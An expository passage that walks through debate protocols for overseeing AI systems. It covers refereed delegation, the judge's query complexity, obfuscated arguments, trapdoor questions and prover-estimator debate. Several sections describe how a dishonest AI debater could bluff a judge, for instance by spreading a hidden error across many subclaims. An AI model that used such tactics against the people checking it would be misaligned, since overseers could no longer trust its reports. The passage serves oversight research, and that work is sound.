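Computer scientists had already used this idea to check the work of untrusted machines. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak computer who sends the same job to several cloud servers. The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest. *Specular* (2022), a paper about blockchains, explains the method for two servers. If they disagree, the client finds the first step at which their computations differ by halving the range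 each round. During this search, the servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, instead of whole states. The client then asks for the state before the disputed step, checks it against the hash that both servers had accepted, and runs the step itself.

The fingerprints save the client from reading large states, but they make the method secure only against servers with limited computing power, because a server with unlimited power could find two different states with the same fingerprint. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), reports that a prototype for Windows programs, tested on live cloud servers, was efficient for both the servers and the client. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) reports that such protocols are now used in settings where telling the truth is rewarded.

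Debate needs a person to judge whether a study has a clear flaw, because a client can't compute that the way it can rerun a disputed machine instruction. The midpoint and written-out protocols allow for a human judge because two provers compete.

### When the debater brings its own proof

In the caffeine example, the researcher supplied the plan. Suppose instead that the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves the model to devise a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. *A* first writes down the plan and its justification, which together serve as a proof, *w*. The debate is then about a procedure that checks whether every step of the justification is clearly correct, and then carries out the plan.

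If the right answer is "no", every possible *w* fails the check, so an honest *B* doesn't have to know a better plan. *B* only has to run the procedure on the *w* that *A* wrote and point to a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the honest debaters' time as O(*T*) in this theorem, although their proof reuses the protocol that takes O(*T* log *T*).

The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has *w*. Finding it may take far longer than *T* steps, and the bound does not include that time. The method covers the questions in NP if the human answers are fixed, and those in MA if they are random. Barnes and Christiano had placed the limit at MA. In both cases, the checking procedure may include questions to people.

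### Answers that vary from person to person

People will disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by sending each question to a randomly chosen person, so the answer is "yes" with some probability. *B* then has no single true record to compare with *A*'s. A dishonest *A* could pick whichever answers suited it, like the debater in the 2018 paper who reported heads a thousand times in a row. That paper left the problem open.

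The solution is to have the debaters toss the coins together. For each step in turn:

1. *A* states the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. The result of the step is "yes" if what remains is no larger than *A*'s probability.
4. *B* may stop the debate and challenge the probability. If *B* never does so, the result of the last step decides the debate.

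Suppose *A* states a probability of 75% and the copies answer 0.62 and 0.91. The sum is 1.53, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the result is "yes". One honest debater is enough to make this fair, because every remainder is equally likely if one number is random and the other was chosen without seeing it. The debaters question copies of each other so that neither can wait for the other's number before choosing its own.

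If *B* challenges the 75%, the judge asks many raters the question, which in the caffeine example is whether the disputed study has the flaw that *A* described. *A* wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

A dishonest *A* can still shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and over many steps these shifts may add up. Whether they matter depends on the computation. If 1,000 survey respondents who were all certain to answer "no" each had a 0.1% chance of answering "yes" instead, the expected share of yeses would rise from 0 to only 0.1%, but the chance of an odd number of yeses would rise from 0 to about 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same contrast to argue that it hardly makes sense to ask whether the number of yeses is odd, since one wrong answer can reverse the result.

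They therefore require the computation *M* to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly its outcome reacts to small errors. If *O* and *O*′ are two oracles that answer with slightly different probabilities, then

|P(*M* ends in "yes" with *O*) − P(*M* ends in "yes" with *O*′)| < *K* × (largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any question).

When *K* is small, small errors have little effect on the result. The protocol is strict enough that, with high probability, *B* challenges any figure that is wrong by 1/(150*K*) or more. The smaller errors that remain then change the probability of the final "yes" by less than *K* × 1/(150*K*), or 1/150. After allowing for bad luck in the sampling, an honest debater wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable.

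The judge now has to ask O(*K*<sup>2</sup>) questions, a number that doesn't depend on *T*. With the constants in the proof and *K* = 1, one challenge still takes nearly 20 million human answers. An honest debater that estimates probabilities by sampling its own predictions needs about 80 million predictions for each step of a million-step plan. The constants needn't be the best possible, because the proof only has to show that the number of questions doesn't grow with *T*. The researchers used different constants when they verified the theorem with the proof-checking program Lean. A few hundred answers are enough to tell a probability of 75% from one of 65%, but then an error of several percentage points could go unnoticed at any step.

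The savings also disappear as *K* grows. For a computation of a million steps, *K* has to be well below 1,000, or the judge saves no work compared with asking about every step. Any computation of *T* steps satisfies the condition if *K* is about as large as *T*, but the theorem is useless then.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step written out | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
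| Midpoints | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Every step written out, random answers | O(*K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*) | O(*K*<sup>2</sup> + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*<sup>2</sup>) |

Random answers account for disagreement between people but not for mistakes that most of them share. If 70% of raters would overlook a certain flaw, an honest debater has to give 70% as the probability that a rater will find no flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such errors as an open problem. They also ask whether the protocols would still work if the debaters could predict human answers only approximately, because the theorems assume that *B* knows what people think well enough never to mistake a right step for a wrong one. The protocols also require that a person could have checked the argument by reading all of it, a restriction that researchers tried to loosen in 2024.

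### How few bits the judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) measures only how much the judge reads, and the debate can be any length. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The judge can read bits of the question or the debate, choosing each one after seeing the ones before.

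Their first main bound concerns functions computed by a logic circuit whose gates have two inputs each. The debate query complexity is at most

log<sub>2</sub>(number of gates) + 3.

The proof uses the written-out protocol again. One debater claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down the value of every gate. The other claims that it outputs 1 and points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the output gate if the first debater wrote 1 there. If the circuit outputs 0, the first debater writes the true values and there is nothing to point to. If it outputs 1, the first debater must either write 1 for the output gate or write at least one value that doesn't follow from its gate's inputs.

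For the earlier circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates, this gives 23 bits. Suppose the second debater points to gate 700,000. The wiring is public, so the judge knows that this is an AND gate and where its inputs come from. An AND gate's value should be 1 only if both inputs are 1, so if the judge reads a value of 1 and inputs of 1 and 0, the value is wrong and the second debater wins.

The debaters could also work through the circuit from the output towards the question, choosing one input of each gate they reach, as in recursive debate. The judge then reads one bit per layer and one bit of the question. This works well for circuits with few layers, but if the million gates form 1,000 layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 when the first debater writes everything out.

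### Which questions need only a few bits

The paper's main theorem is that the judge can decide a problem using O(log *n*) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, where *n* is the length of the question. This class extends PSPACE by giving a machine with polynomial memory an extra string of polynomial length, called advice. The advice may be very hard to compute, but it must be the same for all questions of the same length.

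One half of the proof starts from the 2018 theorem, which gives every problem in PSPACE a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge. A circuit of polynomial size can compute the judge's decision. After the original debate, one debater writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, and the other points to a gate whose value it claims is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate. If the circuit has *m* gates, the new judge reads at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits, which is O(log *n*) because *m* is polynomial in *n*.

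For the other half, suppose a judge reads *a* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, where *a* is a constant. Each bit determines which of two positions it reads next, so across all possible debates it can read fewer than *n*<sup>*a*</sup> positions. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice is a polynomial-size table listing what the judge does after each sequence of bits, and a debate with this judge stays within PSPACE/poly.

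The same counting shows that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so it must read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to one time in three lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is roughly log<sub>2</sub> *n*, where *n* is the question's length in bits, but the theorem allows any constant multiple of that number. For example, if the original judge's circuit has *n*<sup>3</sup> gates, their bound is about 63 bits. This is still tiny, but the method needs an explicit circuit for the judge, and nobody has one for a human judge. The paper's open problems include judges whose workings are opaque and judgments about human values.

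### A cheap verdict can still need an expensive debate

The 2026 paper assumes all-powerful debaters and charges nothing for their computation. When they write out a circuit, however, it is easy to add up what they have to do, because each debater evaluates every gate once:

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Gates an honest debater evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>20</sup> | 23 | about a million |
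| 2<sup>40</sup> | 43 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 103 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

A real computer could play both sides of the debate about the first circuit. The debaters would never finish with the last circuit, although the judge's job is still easy.

The debaters' work is even easier to overlook in the theorem about PSPACE/poly, because the debate can be short. The debaters play the original debate and then write out the judge's circuit, which has polynomial size. But they still have to choose good moves in the original debate. In the prime-counting example, checking the judge's sums gate by gate would save the judge some reading, but the honest debater would still need the same 10<sup>15</sup> steps to count the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>. In an obfuscated argument, the judge could confirm the flaw after reading very little, but only if the honest debater could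 find it.

The amount the judge has to read is therefore not what limits debate, and reducing it doesn't help an honest debater who doesn't know which part of the argument to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the debaters have limited computation.

Canetti and colleagues prove that, in a related setting, someone has to do a lot of work. They consider a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, when checking one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. With two competing provers, at least one of them honest, the researcher needs only one experiment to almost always pick a model whose error rate exceeds the better model's by at most a small fraction of that rate. But if the provers know nothing about the models in advance, they may have to query them exponentially many times.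 Even with full access to the models' code, the provers have no fast method in general unless problems such as satisfiability can also be solved quickly, and most researchers believe those take exponential time.

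## 2024: when the human-checkable argument is far longer than the model's own reasoning

In the protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to *T*, the number of steps in the human-checkable argument. But a model may need far fewer than *T* steps to find the answer, because one of its steps can correspond to thousands of steps in an argument that a person could follow. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving addressed this case in June 2024 in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

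### An argument from the extended Church-Turing thesis

One objection to written-out debate is that some of a model's reasoning may not break down into human-checkable steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving answer it with the extended Church-Turing thesis. Under this thesis, a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that *t* steps become at most a fixed power of *t*. Human judgment and whatever the model does are both computations, so a person's way of reaching the model's answer should be only polynomially longer than the model's own.

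The thesis is a conjecture, and quantum computers may be an exception to it. Simon Marshall, who works on debate at AISI, has proved under some mild assumptions that if ordinary computers could match quantum computers on every function, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses this way. The exception matters little for debate as long as the models run on ordinary chips.

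A more serious difficulty is that simulating a model doesn't justify its answer. A neural network computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, each of which a person can check with pencil and paper. In this sense, every network comes with a human-checkable argument about as long as its own computation. But that argument shows only that the network outputs "yes", which gives the judge no reason to believe that "yes" is correct. The judge would also have to know why the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, are a good guide to the question. Those weights came from training on an enormous amount of data.

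Brown-Cohen and Irving suppose that the human-checkable argument has about *T* steps, where *T* is the number of entries in the training dataset, while the model has learned shortcuts that need only *T*<sup>1/100</sup> steps. The exponent is an exaggeration, since for a dataset of ten trillion words it would give fewer than one and a half steps. A cube root would give about 21,500. The physicist in Barnes's example uses a similar shortcut when she applies in one step a rule she learned from a million problems.

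AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives the same difficulty as one reason training by debate might take too long. Knowledge that a model holds as heuristics may be hard to translate into deductive arguments. The extended Church-Turing thesis allows for this, because it doesn't limit how large the power of *t* can be.

### A cubic gap is enough

Suppose a model reaches its answer in a million steps, and the length of the human-checkable argument grows as the cube of that number. The argument then has 10<sup>18</sup> steps. The table shows how long a debater would need to write such arguments at a million steps per second.

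| Human-checkable steps for *t* model steps | Length when *t* is a million | Time to write it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × *t* | 10<sup>9</sup> | 17 minutes |
| *t*<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 12 days |
| *t*<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 32,000 years |
| *t*<sup>100</sup> | 10<sup>600</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>586</sup> years |

The last row uses Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustrative exponent of 100. With it, even a model that took only two steps would need an argument of 2<sup>100</sup> steps, as many as the prime-counting tree has leaves.

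According to complexity theory, written-out debate can still settle the question in the third row, because *t*<sup>3</sup> is a polynomial. When Barnes and Christiano regretted falling back from PSPACE to MA, they were describing what written-out debate can cover if any polynomial number of steps is feasible. In practice it covers less, because neither debater can write out 10<sup>18</sup> steps.

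An argument can therefore be too large to write down without being exponentially large. For example, a tree with a million subclaims per claim and a depth of only three has 10<sup>18</sup> leaves.

People's mistakes also matter more in long arguments. If people misjudge one step in a billion, an argument of 10<sup>18</sup> steps contains a billion misjudged steps, and its conclusion may be wrong even if nobody cheats. A protocol that only reaches the same conclusion faster doesn't correct these errors. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

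### Two oracles

To study such cases, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle to the 2023 model. The human-judgment oracle *H* answers questions as a person would. The debater oracle *D* represents everything an AI model has learned to recognise immediately. Consulting either oracle takes one step, and the answer is "yes", "no" or "I don't know". *D* can answer every question that *H* can, and some to which *H* answers "I don't know".

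If *D* and *H* were unrelated, *D* could give answers that people have no way to check. The formal model therefore assumes that a program can work out *D*'s answer to a question *z* by querying only *H*. The program takes O(*c*(|*z*|)) steps, where |*z*| is the length of the question and *c* gives the number of human-checkable steps needed to replace one step of the AI model's reasoning.

In the caffeine example, *D* might see from one reading of a study that its random assignment of students had failed. A person asked whether it had failed would say "I don't know", but could answer a series of smaller questions about how the researchers recruited students, how many dropped out and whether the two groups had similar grades at the start. The cost function counts those smaller questions and the work of combining the answers.

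This is rather generous to people, because the human oracle says it doesn't know whenever a question is too hard for it, while real people often give a confident wrong answer.

Both debaters also consult the same *D*, which corresponds to the 2018 proposal to use the same model on both sides. In later comments on a successor to this formal model, Irving wrote that the theory needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". He expects this invariant to fail if one debater is stronger than the other or is a very different model.

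### Unpacking one answer

Suppose a model's reasoning takes *t* steps, each of which may be a question to *D*, and unpacking one of these questions takes another *t* steps. Writing out the whole human-checkable argument then takes *t* × *t* = *t*<sup>2</sup> steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving first try to avoid this with a recursive debate of depth two, between a debater *A* who defends the answer and an opponent *B*:

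1. *A* writes out its reasoning, including the answers it claims to have from *D*.
2. *B* points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. *A* unpacks that step alone into human-checkable steps.
4. *B* points to one of these.
5. The judge checks it, with at most one question to a person.

*A* now writes 2*t* steps. If *t* is a million, that is two million steps instead of a trillion. *B*'s work also stays manageable, because *B* consults *D* once for each entry in the first text, finds an entry where *A*'s answer differs from *D*'s, and then checks one unpacked answer.

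The same method extends to a series of debater oracles, each stronger than the last, where a program of about *t* steps can work out any answer of one oracle by consulting only the next weaker one. The weakest relies on people. With *k* levels, the debaters need O(*k* × *t*) steps, whereas the full argument has O(*t*<sup>*k*</sup>). For a million steps and three levels, the debaters need about three million steps instead of 10<sup>18</sup>, which would close the cubic gap completely. If *A* has to find a solution before checking it, *A* writes the solution down first and the debate then runs the same way.

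This revives the hope of 2018 on a smaller scale, and again the opponent must know which path to take.

### One wrong answer in a million

*B* can choose the right entry only if *D* knows the answers. Suppose *D* would say "I don't know" to every question in *A*'s text, but *A* writes "yes" or "no" for each and gets exactly one wrong. Neither debater knows which answer is wrong, so this is an obfuscated argument.

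*B* may dispute only one entry. If there are a million entries and *B* guesses, it finds the incorrect one in one out of a million debates on average. To be certain, it has to unpack all *t* entries, which takes *t* steps each, or *t*<sup>2</sup> in total. Writing out the whole argument would also take *t*<sup>2</sup> steps, so the recursive format saves nothing.

The definitions are a little loose about what unpacking a question does. Taken literally, it reproduces *D*'s own answer, even when that answer is "I don't know". *B* could then dispute any entry and show that *A* had no basis for it. The obfuscated argument works if unpacking instead settles the question, even when *D* can't. A judge who wants the truth needs this second kind of unpacking, but *B* then has no easy way to prove that *A* is bluffing.

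Brown-Cohen and Irving adapt the 2020 factoring example to show that *A* can bluff with little computation. *A* claims that *x*, the product of two large secret primes, is prime. It divides the numbers up to *x* into *t* intervals, rather than the two ranges used in 2020, and says of each interval that it contains no prime factor of *x*. At most two of these statements are false. If *t* is a million, *A* has replaced the easy question of whether *x* is prime with a million hard questions about where its factors lie.

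*A* has to choose the intervals carefully. If *x* is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, a million intervals of equal width would put both factors in the first one, and *B* would know which interval held them. *A* would have to divide the range of 1,024-bit numbers more finely, and even a million intervals within that range would each hold about 10<sup>302</sup> numbers, far too many for *B* to try one by one. This makes the example harder for *B* than the simple case above, in which *B* could check one entry in *t* steps.

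### Asking a question with a planted answer

In these debates, *A* lies partly about itself, since it claims to know things that *D* doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and Irving propose letting *B* expose this lie by making up a new question of the same kind, built around an answer that only *B* knows. They call this a trapdoor.

In the factoring example, *B* picks two large primes *p*′ and *q*′ and multiplies them to get a new number *y*. It then asks a copy of *A* that hasn't seen the debate whether *y* has a prime factor in an interval containing *p*′. If the copy says no, as *A* did for every interval of *x*, *B* reveals *p*′ and the judge divides *y* by it, so *B* doesn't need to find the factors of *x*.

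The recursive debate changes as follows:

1. *A* writes out its reasoning as before.
2. *B* either disputes one of the entries or puts a planted question to a fresh copy of *A*.
3. If the copy answers the planted question wrongly, *B* may continue the debate on that question. If the copy answers correctly, *B* has to dispute an entry from the original text.
4. *A* unpacks its answer to the chosen question, and the debate goes on until the judge can check a single step.

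This works only if two conditions hold. *B* must be able to create a question together with its answer, even though *D* couldn't answer the question alone. *A* must also be unable to tell planted questions from the ones that come up in debates. Otherwise, the copy will admit ignorance whenever it recognises a planted question, and *A* will go on bluffing about the real ones.

Suppose *A* claims that a program is safe because none of its 1,000 functions contains a certain kind of fault. *B* could take a similar function, add such a fault and ask a copy of *A* whether the function is safe. This easily meets the first condition, because adding a fault is much less work than finding one. The second condition is harder to meet, because a fault added on purpose may look different from one left by accident, and a capable model might learn to tell them apart.

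### Two problems with a hash function

Brown-Cohen and Irving give two problems that look almost alike, but *B* can plant an answer in only one of them. Both use a cryptographic hash function *h*, a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output or steer it towards a chosen value. It takes two strings of *n* bits and returns one string of *n* bits.

In the first problem, *B* can't plant an answer. Someone supplies a random string *x*, and the task is to find a string *w* for which *h*(*x*, *w*) equals a fixed value, such as *n* zeros. Anyone can check a proposed *w* by running *h* once. To plant an answer, *B* would need an *x* that looks random and a *w* that fits it. But the hash function makes it hard to find even one pair that gives the fixed value. With *n* = 256, *B* would expect to try about 10<sup>77</sup> pairs before finding one, so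 it has no advantage over *A*.

In the second problem, the task is to find a *w* for which *h*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, given random strings *x* and *y*. *B* can now start from a solution by picking *x* and *w* at random and running *h* once to get *y*. It then hands over *x* and *y* but keeps *w* secret. *A* cannot feasibly tell this pair from two strings chosen independently, so both conditions hold.

The difference seems to be that *B* is free to choose the output in the second problem. The same freedom helps with some other well-known problems. For satisfiability, *B* can choose a value for every variable and then negate variables in the formula so that those values make it true. If the question is whether a network contains a large group of points all linked to one another, *B* can pick a group and add the missing links.

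*B* rarely has such freedom with real questions. In the caffeine debate, *B* would have to invent a study that had a known flaw but looked like a typical published study. More generally, *B* has to choose *x* and *w* together so that *x* and the resulting output look like a question that might come up naturally. Brown-Cohen and Irving have no general method for this.

### Why simply assuming enough variety doesn't work

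They consider an assumption that would guarantee planted answers for any question of the form "is there a *w* that passes this test?" The assumption is that each such question comes up about as often as its opposite, "is there a *w* that fails this test?", up to a polynomial factor. *B* could then pick *x* and *w* at random and run the test. If *w* passes, *B* asks the original question, and if *w* fails, it asks the opposite one. Either way, *B* already has a *w* that proves the answer is yes.

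Brown-Cohen and Irving reject this assumption because it can turn easy questions into intractable ones. In a network of 1,000 points, for example, an ordinary search working outwards from one point can quickly determine whether a route to another point exists that has at most 500 links and no repeated points. The opposite question is whether there is a route with more than 500 links, again with no repeated points. Finding such long routes is NP-hard in general, so a debater that is good at finding short routes may not know whether a long one exists.

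Under this assumption, honest debaters would therefore have to answer questions that no bounded debater can be expected to solve. An honest *A* could know everything about short routes and still fail the challenge without bluffing.

### When the copy answers "I don't know"

A commenter on the post asked why *A*'s copy couldn't say "I don't know". Even without seeing the debate, the copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of *y*, and it could behave differently than it did with *x*.

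In a reply, the researchers conceded this gap. For the method to work, someone would have to show that the planted questions are about as hard as the real ones. Repeated answers of "I don't know" would then be evidence that *A* can't reliably answer the real questions either. The researchers did not know how to state this similarity both precisely and usefully.

If *A* can answer "I don't know" without penalty, a dishonest *A* can escape every challenge. But if that answer makes *A* lose, a dishonest *B* can beat an honest *A* by asking a question harder than anything in the debate. An honest *A* that has correctly explained a contract, for instance, shouldn't lose because it can't factor a 2,048-bit number. A fair rule needs a definition of when two questions are closely enough related, and for most subjects nobody has one that works.

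Another commenter hoped to show that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances. The dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may be recognisably hard elsewhere. One example was a model that has learned to translate using text in one language alone. A person can't check its reasons against a dictionary, but a false translation might soon contradict itself. But the commenter also thought that "I learnt this from many relevant examples" was a central kind of argument, and this kind spreads easily over many leaves.

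The response was that weak forms of the problem are probably common. When asked for the best of something, a model may stop at the best answer it has found so far, even though it can predict that more work would turn up a better one. *B* can often win such a debate if it gets more computation than *A*. Developers could run the debate twice, giving each side more computation once, and see whether the outcome changes.

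Extra effort doesn't help with factoring in this way. A debater that spends twice as long searching for a factor usually still has nothing to show, and when it does succeed, it gets the whole answer at once. The response suggested that a solution would have to show that such wide gaps occur only in problems with some extra structure that *B* can exploit, as it exploits the ease of multiplying primes.

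Brown-Cohen and Irving left open which questions planted answers can settle, and they asked for natural problems that split into hard subproblems where planting fails. They also suggested using the fact that real questions come from a particular source, such as the training data, rather than from an adversary. UK AISI still wrote in its May 2025 research agenda that honesty "can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games". By then the researchers had turned to another protocol, prover-estimator debate, which the reply to the first commenter had already described as having better properties. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in June 2025.

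## 2025 to 2026: prover-estimator debate and its corrected theorem

In recursive debate, an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has to pick a branch without knowing where the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate lets the honest debater state its uncertainty instead. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and it scores only if it is right.

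Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and revised their paper on 23 July 2026. They say in the revision that the first preprint's main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, and they credit Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun with fixing it. The debate's structure stayed much the same, but the guarantees changed considerably.

### The rounds of a debate

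Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule that says what the subclaims imply for the claim above them, for example that the claim is true if most of its subclaims are. They also fix a number ρ (rho) of at least 1, which limits how strongly errors about the subclaims may affect the claim. If the argument tree has depth *d*, the debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The judge draws a "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and the prover earns 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> if the draw matches its answer.
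2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines the probability of each single subclaim.
5. The judge draws one combination at random with these probabilities and applies the agreed rule to it. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and otherwise loses points.
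6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 with it.
7. At the bottom of the tree, the judge assesses the last claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

When the current claim has *k* levels below it, the prover's reward is

ρ<sup>−*k*</sup> × *a* × (*M* − *p*).

Here *a* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". *M* is 1 if the draw gives "true" and 0 if it gives "false", and *p* is the estimator's probability for the claim. The estimator receives the opposite amount. Since *k* falls by one each round, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round, from 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> in the first round to 1 when the judge decides.

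In the last step, as in cross-examination, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument that the judge examines.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which.

The estimator says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, whereas the opponent in recursive debate has to guess which it is. The main claim is false in every combination the estimator considers possible, which agrees with the probability of 0 it gave that claim at the start. The prover therefore gains nothing in the first round. It also earns nothing for its initial answer, because it said "yes" and the draw was certain to be "no".

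Each subclaim now has a probability of 90%. The prover picks one, and since most of them are true, it says that 90% is too low. Suppose this subclaim is simple enough for the judge to assess. Nine times in ten it is true, and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of 0. If the prover hides the flaw again by splitting the subclaim into ten more, the estimator gives each of these a probability of 99%. The prover then gains 0.01 in 99 out of 100 debates and loses 0.99 in the other one.

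Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a software change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the author probably can't either. Under the new rules, the reviewer only has to give probabilities that the author can't improve on.

### Soundness: probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth

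A real prover may have partial information about where the flaw is. If it can detect that subclaims about dates are false more often than subclaims about names, it can exploit an estimator that assigns every subclaim a 90% probability of being true. The estimator's probabilities therefore need to account for any information the prover could use against it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with the idea of indistinguishability. Let *x* stand for the claims in a round, *g*(*x*) for the true answers to the subclaims and *h*(*x*) for the estimator's probabilities. Take a collection of small programs that can consult the prover. Each program *f* receives the claims, a set of answers *z* and the estimator's probabilities, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to a tolerance δ, if every program in the collection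 satisfies

|average of *f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) with *z* from *g*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) with *z* from *h*(*x*)| < δ.

None of these programs can distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. One of the programs calculates the prover's reward. If the answers were drawn from the estimator's probabilities, those probabilities would contain no errors, so no prediction about errors would earn a reward on average. The prover can therefore gain only slightly more when the answers are true. Its average gain is provably below 2δ in each round.

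To show that such probabilities exist, the proof builds them step by step:

1. Start with the same probability for every combination of answers.
2. Look for a program that can still tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth by at least δ.
3. Shift the probabilities so as to reduce the difference this program has found.
4. Repeat until no program succeeds.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly corrects a guess in response to objections, each of which may depend on the current guess. A known bound on the method's errors guarantees that it stops. The number of corrections depends on δ and on the number of combinations, 2<sup>*q*</sup>, but not on the size of the prover's neural network. Each correction involves a query to the prover, so the finished estimator is a small program that makes these queries.

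Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires a comparison with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions that come up in training, so a dishonest prover may still gain on some of them.

### Completeness: why the argument must be stable

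A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose the prover supports a true claim with ten true subclaims that all have to hold. The estimator says that the claim is false because exactly one of the ten is false, but that it doesn't know which. It is completely wrong about the claim, but its probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. If each subclaim is split into ten more in the same way, the error on each new subclaim is only 0.01.

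Stability limits the effect of small errors of this kind. A way of splitting a claim is stable with parameter ρ if the agreed rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρε whenever the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. This must hold even if the estimator's errors tend to occur together. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

For a majority vote among nine subclaims, of which six are true and three false, ρ is 3. The vote is overturned only if at least two of the six true subclaims come out false. If the estimator is off by at most ε on each of them, a draw contains at most 6ε such errors on average. Overturning the vote takes at least two errors, so its probability is at most 6ε/2 = 3ε. The estimator can reach this limit by assigning a probability of 3ε to the event that exactly two of the true subclaims come out false, with all 15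 possible pairs equally likely. Each true subclaim belongs to five of those pairs, so the estimator is off by 3ε × 5/15 = ε on each. With an error of 0.2 on each true subclaim, the estimator can justify an error of 0.6 on the claim.

| Rule | True subclaims | Errors needed to overturn the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must be true | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority of nine | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Majority of nine | 6 | 2 | 3 |
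| Majority of nine | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Majority of nine | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |

An estimator can thus shrink its errors by a factor of ρ each round without contradicting itself, so the stakes grow by the same factor. Suppose every claim in a tree of depth two rests on a vote of six to three, so that ρ = 3 and the stakes are 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The honest prover correctly says "yes", but the estimator gives the claim a probability of only 40%.

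If the estimator keeps up the lie, it stays consistent by giving true subclaims a probability of 80% in the first round and about 93.3% in the second. The prover gains nothing on average in these rounds, but the judge then finds the last claim true, and the prover gains 1 × 0.067. If the estimator tells the truth in the first round, the draw contradicts its 40% estimate and the prover gains 0.6/9, which is also 0.067. In both cases the prover also gains 0.4/27, or 0.015, for its initial answer, for an average total of about 0.081. An honest estimator would have lost only 1/27, or 0.037.

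The same cancellation works at any depth. An honest prover who knows every answer and always picks the subclaim with the largest error averages at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does.

### What changed from the first preprint

In the first version, the estimator gave its probabilities one at a time, and each could depend on the outcomes of earlier draws. Stability meant that if all these conditional probabilities were off by less than ε, the claim's probability was off by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which someone who is 90% confident in each subclaim should be, say, 95% confident in the main claim.

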